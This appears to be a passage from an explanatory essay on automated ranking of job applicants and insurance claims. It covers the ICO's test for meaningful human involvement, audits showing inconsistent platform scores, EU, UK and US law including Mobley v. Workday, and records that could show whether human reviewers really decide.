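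Applicants exaggerate by different amounts, which adds error to the score. If they all exaggerated by the same amount, their order would stay the same, and the selection would change only if there were a fixed pass mark. Those who already describe themselves as highly analytical also have little room to score higher, so the scale separates them less well from the rest.

Goergen and colleagues calculated that, with an illustrative pass mark of 6 on the seven-point scale, 27% of participants would pass only under AI assessment. This probably overstates the effect, because some people who answered the same questions on two different days would pass only once, whatever the pass mark. The effect was also modest among 278 freelancers applying for what they believed was real work. They rated themselves 4.41 out of 7 for AI and 4.02 for a human, although the researchers could not guarantee random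 assignment on the platform.

The shift disappeared when participants first wrote down why an algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected. An employer could try something similar by telling applicants which qualities the software scores. That would correct mistaken guesses about what it rewards, but it would also tell applicants which qualities to exaggerate, so an interviewer would still need to check their claims.

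## Audits and law: whether the human really decides

Employers usually describe ranking software as decision support, meaning software that advises a person who then decides. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then Britain's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and most thought their hiring managers were making the decisions. But the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) concludes that many of these employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions for part of the process.

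In *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of that report, the ICO says managers typically looked at scores on a dashboard and picked by hand who went through. But it often saw signs that they were unlikely to look at low-ranked candidates' scores or answers. A person weighed up the successful candidates' answers but might only click to confirm the software's low scores for the others.

The employers had volunteered, and the ICO did not audit them, so we can't infer from its findings how common the problem is. The findings also don't show that the unread candidates deserved better. According to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), 16 companies had acted on the regulator's recommendations by the end of March.

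### The test, applied to a ranked list

The UK Information Commissioner's Office asks whether someone can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), adds that this person should understand the system's limits and consider the information behind the decision. The reviewer has to do this for every candidate, so spot checks aren't enough, and neither is helping to design the software.

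The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* works through a ranked list similar to those described earlier. The table applies the ICO's reasoning to an invented job with 300 applicants.

| What happens to the applicant | Number | Who decides, by the ICO's test |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks a required licence, and the software rejects them | 20 | The employer, in advance |
| Scores below the pass mark and gets an automatic rejection | 100 | The software |
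| Passes, but the manager rejects them unread | 130 | The software |
| Passes, and the manager reads the file and rejects them | 38 | The manager |
| Gets an interview with the manager | 12 | The manager |

The software therefore decides for 230 of the 300 applicants, although the manager clicked "reject" for 130 of them. The licence question doesn't count as automated decision-making because the software only applies a yes-or-no rule that a person set. An employer also sets the pass mark, but the software has to evaluate the applicant to produce the score.

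Even the 38 would count as the manager's decisions only if she really considered them. In one of the ICO's examples, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green, and the manager only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager was trained to review everyone.

An employer can respond by having someone consider every candidate, or by accepting that the software decides and adding legal safeguards. The average pymetrics position drew 2,404 applications, which would take 40 hours to read at a minute each. In *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper expects many employers with large volumes of applications to accept automated decisions instead.

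The safeguards include telling candidates about the decision, letting them comment on it and contest it, and giving them a human review if they ask. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls this review "human intervention", to distinguish it from human involvement before the decision. Reviewing decisions on request takes less work than reading every file, because only some candidates will ask.

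A ranking is hard to contest. An applicant rejected for lacking a licence can send a copy of it, but one ranked 60th for 12 interviews may be fully qualified and still can't show that the ranking was wrong without knowing about the 59 people ranked higher.

### Identical CVs, different scores

Reviewers also need to know how far they can rely on a score. The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026 and published the results in *Humanless Resources?* that July. Its staff posed as an employer and created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two researchers each sent their own CV to the listings for one of the roles, so each platform scored the same CV ten times for the same job.

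Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for the legal CV and from 1.9 to 3.3 for the technologist CV. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten technologist applications the same 28% match. When the researchers gave identical scripted answers in Talenteria's AI video interviews, the scores for the legal role ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

Differences of this size matter most near a cutoff. According to the *Technical Annex* (2026), the researchers told Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6 and to send those between 6 and 9 to interview. In that round, two of the identical legal applications scored below 6. The filter also malfunctioned, leaving those two uncategorised and rejecting only two technologist applications, though every technologist application had scored below 6.

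The platforms also gave higher scores to CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job advert. On Talenteria, the worst score for the technologist's ChatGPT version was 4.4, well above the best score for the researcher's own version. But the ChatGPT version left out the names of employers and universities and had a placeholder for the degree. It also borrowed the advert's wording, so the test can't show whether the software rewarded AI writing or just matching keywords.

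These were small tests in free trial accounts, using two real people's CVs and no measure of how good either candidate was. Talenteria (2026) replied that it couldn't comment conclusively without the underlying data, and that qualified recruiters may also weigh the same CV differently. The second point is fair, and nobody sent these CVs to several recruiters for comparison. The company also said it had since moved to a newer AI model and let recruiters replace the match score with their own, which they couldn't do during the tests. Manatal did not respond.

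Averaging several runs would reduce the variation in these scores, as it would for admissions scores, but it would not correct a consistent preference for borrowed wording. The platform could also show the range of scores, because a recruiter who sees only "5.5" has no reason to suspect that the same file might have scored 7.2.

### European data protection law

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Because the article covers only solely automated decisions, an organisation could try to avoid it by having a person sign off on each result.

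In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a bank had refused to lend to her. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could avoid the rules by pointing to the bank, and the bank might be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated.

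By the same reasoning, a vendor that scores job applicants could be making automated decisions about the people whose files the employer never opens. But the ruling concerned lending, and it doesn't specify exactly how heavily the user must rely on the score. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score is a clearer case of heavy reliance than a manager who reads the top 40 files and interviews 12 people.

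The order of a list may sometimes be a decision too. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, says in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that this can't be ruled out for the way online platforms arrange content, especially where the consequences are serious.

The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a fine of about €825 million, which also covered poor information about profiling. In November 2026 the EDPB chose the topic of its members' joint enforcement work for 2027, which is automated decision-making in recruitment, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

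### The UK after February 2026

Britain changed its version of Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains that the law used to prohibit such decisions with narrow exceptions, but since 5 February 2026 has generally allowed them with safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

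An example from the older draft guidance in the ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* shows the effect of the change. A company uses test scores to eliminate half its candidates without anyone considering their overall performance. The guidance called this unlawful unless the company could rely on an exception. Now the company can generally do it if it has a lawful basis and provides the safeguards.

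The details are still unsettled. The consultation on the new guidance closed in May, and the Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September. The regulator was still collecting evidence in the autumn for a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026).

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems according to their purpose, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and deciding who gets into a school or university. The Act exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as those that only prepare files, but it never exempts one that profiles people. Ranking applicants by predicted suitability will normally count as profiling, so software that does this stays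 high-risk even if a recruiter reads every file.

Developers of high-risk systems will have to design them so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse their output. Employers and colleges will have to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late (National Law Review, 2026). Only one standard had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month.

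In insurance, Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not claims handling. Its entry on credit scoring also exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A car insurer's fraud score will therefore usually fall outside the high-risk rules, though data protection law still applies to it.

### New York, California and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to get an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's.

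An employer can conclude that the law doesn't apply if it decides that its recruiters give the score less weight than the interview. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools and don't have to explain why. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

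California's employment discrimination regulations, in force since October 2025, cover systems that make decisions or help a person make them, and require employers to keep the related records for four years. The state's privacy rules on automated decision-making cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply. Under the privacy rules, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

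Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about jobs, education, insurance and some other matters. Under that wording, having a human make the final choice would not by itself have exempted a system. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main American court case on who is responsible for automated rejections is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued in 2023, alleging discrimination based on age, race and disability.

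Workday argued that its customers, not Workday, made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Mobley had alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, a part of hiring that employers traditionally do themselves. A vendor may therefore be liable even if its customer makes the final choice, and the employer can still be liable.

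In May 2025 the judge let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they could join the age claim. Workday objected that its tools affected applicants differently at different employers. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the judge treated the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" as a single policy. The shared injury was losing the chance to compete on equal terms. A low ranking could cause that injury even if a recruiter made every rejection. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* notes that Workday can ask the court to reconsider once both sides have exchanged evidence.

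The age claim relies on *disparate impact*, the principle that a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended the harm. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age law doesn't give applicants this protection, and HR Dive notes that two appeals courts had taken that view, but Judge Lin disagreed. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that she also refused to dismiss claims under California law in June, and to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question on 6 July. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

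Private lawsuits of this kind have become more important because the federal government has reduced its own enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws.

### Rules for insurance claims

Insurance supervisors mostly regulate how insurers manage AI. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents American state regulators, adopted a model bulletin that many states have since issued. It tells insurers to have a written programme for governing AI, including in claims and fraud detection, and to take responsibility for tools they buy. Insurers can match their controls to the risk, which depends partly on how far humans are involved in the final decision. An insurer that overstates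 its adjusters' role might apply weaker controls than it should.

The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, published an opinion in August 2025 on AI systems outside the AI Act's high-risk list. EIOPA expects insurers to provide human oversight, keep records and treat customers fairly, with measures proportionate to the risk. California has a stricter rule for health insurance, which requires a qualified clinician, not software alone, to decide whether care is medically necessary.

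The ICO's test has a different effect in claims handling because insurers normally pay claims that no person reviews. The customers who most need a person's judgement are those with high fraud scores, and an adjuster usually reviews their files. If software withholds payment before that review, this may count as a significant automated decision. Similarly, the draft British guidance says that freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can count as one.

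For colleges, the British test would matter most where a score decides which files staff read. If the university in Lee and colleagues' study had read only the top 20% of files and rejected the rest, the software would have made most of the university's admissions decisions under that test.

### What a human requirement protects, and what it can hide

A person who considers a file carefully can catch some errors that software can't. A recruiter would have noticed the placeholder where the degree should have been, and probably wouldn't have marked down a programmer for knowing Rust instead of Java, as Talenteria's screening question did. A named decision-maker can also give reasons, hear a complaint and answer for the result. These benefits matter to applicants, who in the survey described earlier wanted a human to decide even when the machine made few mistakes.

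But if the law's protections depend on whether a human is involved, employers have a reason to claim that one is. Suppose a recruiter spent ten seconds on each of the 230 applicants in the example whose files nobody had considered, about 38 minutes in total. If a regulator accepted this as meaningful human involvement, those applicants would lose their statutory right to contest the decision. The ICO would probably not accept it, but it would first have to find out how brief the reviews were.

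A recruiter who is sincerely involved in the decision could satisfy the regulator and still choose worse candidates. The ICO tells employers not to give the software's recommendations disproportionate weight, but formulas have often predicted job performance better than experts, and managers who frequently overrode a job test made worse hires.

Rules like the AI Act's and California's employment regulations avoid part of this problem, because employers gain nothing by exaggerating the human's role. But they also burden employers whose recruiters do read every file. On balance, it seems better to give applicants rights to notice and challenge whenever a score strongly affects the result. Regulators could then treat good human review as one way to reduce errors, rather than a reason to withdraw those rights.

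### Records that would show real involvement

Recruitment and claims software could log most of what a regulator would need to know.

| Record | Warning sign | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened before rejection | Many rejections of unopened files | An open file may still be unread |
| Time per file | Minutes for high scorers, seconds for low ones | Reviewers can leave files open |
| Override rate, in both directions | Almost no overrides, even among close scores | Random overrides look like informed ones |
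| Reasons given for each decision | Reasons that repeat the software's summary | People can invent reasons afterwards |
| Blind review of a sample of rejected candidates | Reviewers would have advanced many of them | The reviewers can also be wrong |

The override rate should be compared with how often a recruiter would disagree with the ranking without seeing it. Suppose the recruiter and the software each have a validity of 0.5, with unrelated errors. When two candidates' scores differ by half a standard deviation, a recruiter who hasn't seen the ranking would prefer the higher scorer only about 54% of the time. If one who has seen it agrees on 95% of such pairs, she is probably following it. She may have good reason to, but then she isn't giving a second opinion. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes a similar view from the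 ICO, which warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with a system and couldn't show they had genuinely assessed its output.

For the sampled review, an employer could mix rejected files with shortlisted ones, hide the scores and ask experienced recruiters whom they would interview. This would measure how many promising candidates the process is losing, which click logs can't do. But if the recruiters would have interviewed none of 100 randomly chosen rejected candidates, the true share worth interviewing could still be about 3%, or roughly 70 people in a pool of 2,400. Under the ICO's guidance, such a review also can't turn automated rejections into human decisions.

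An employer could also plant a few wrong scores and see whether reviewers notice, then correct them before they affect anyone.
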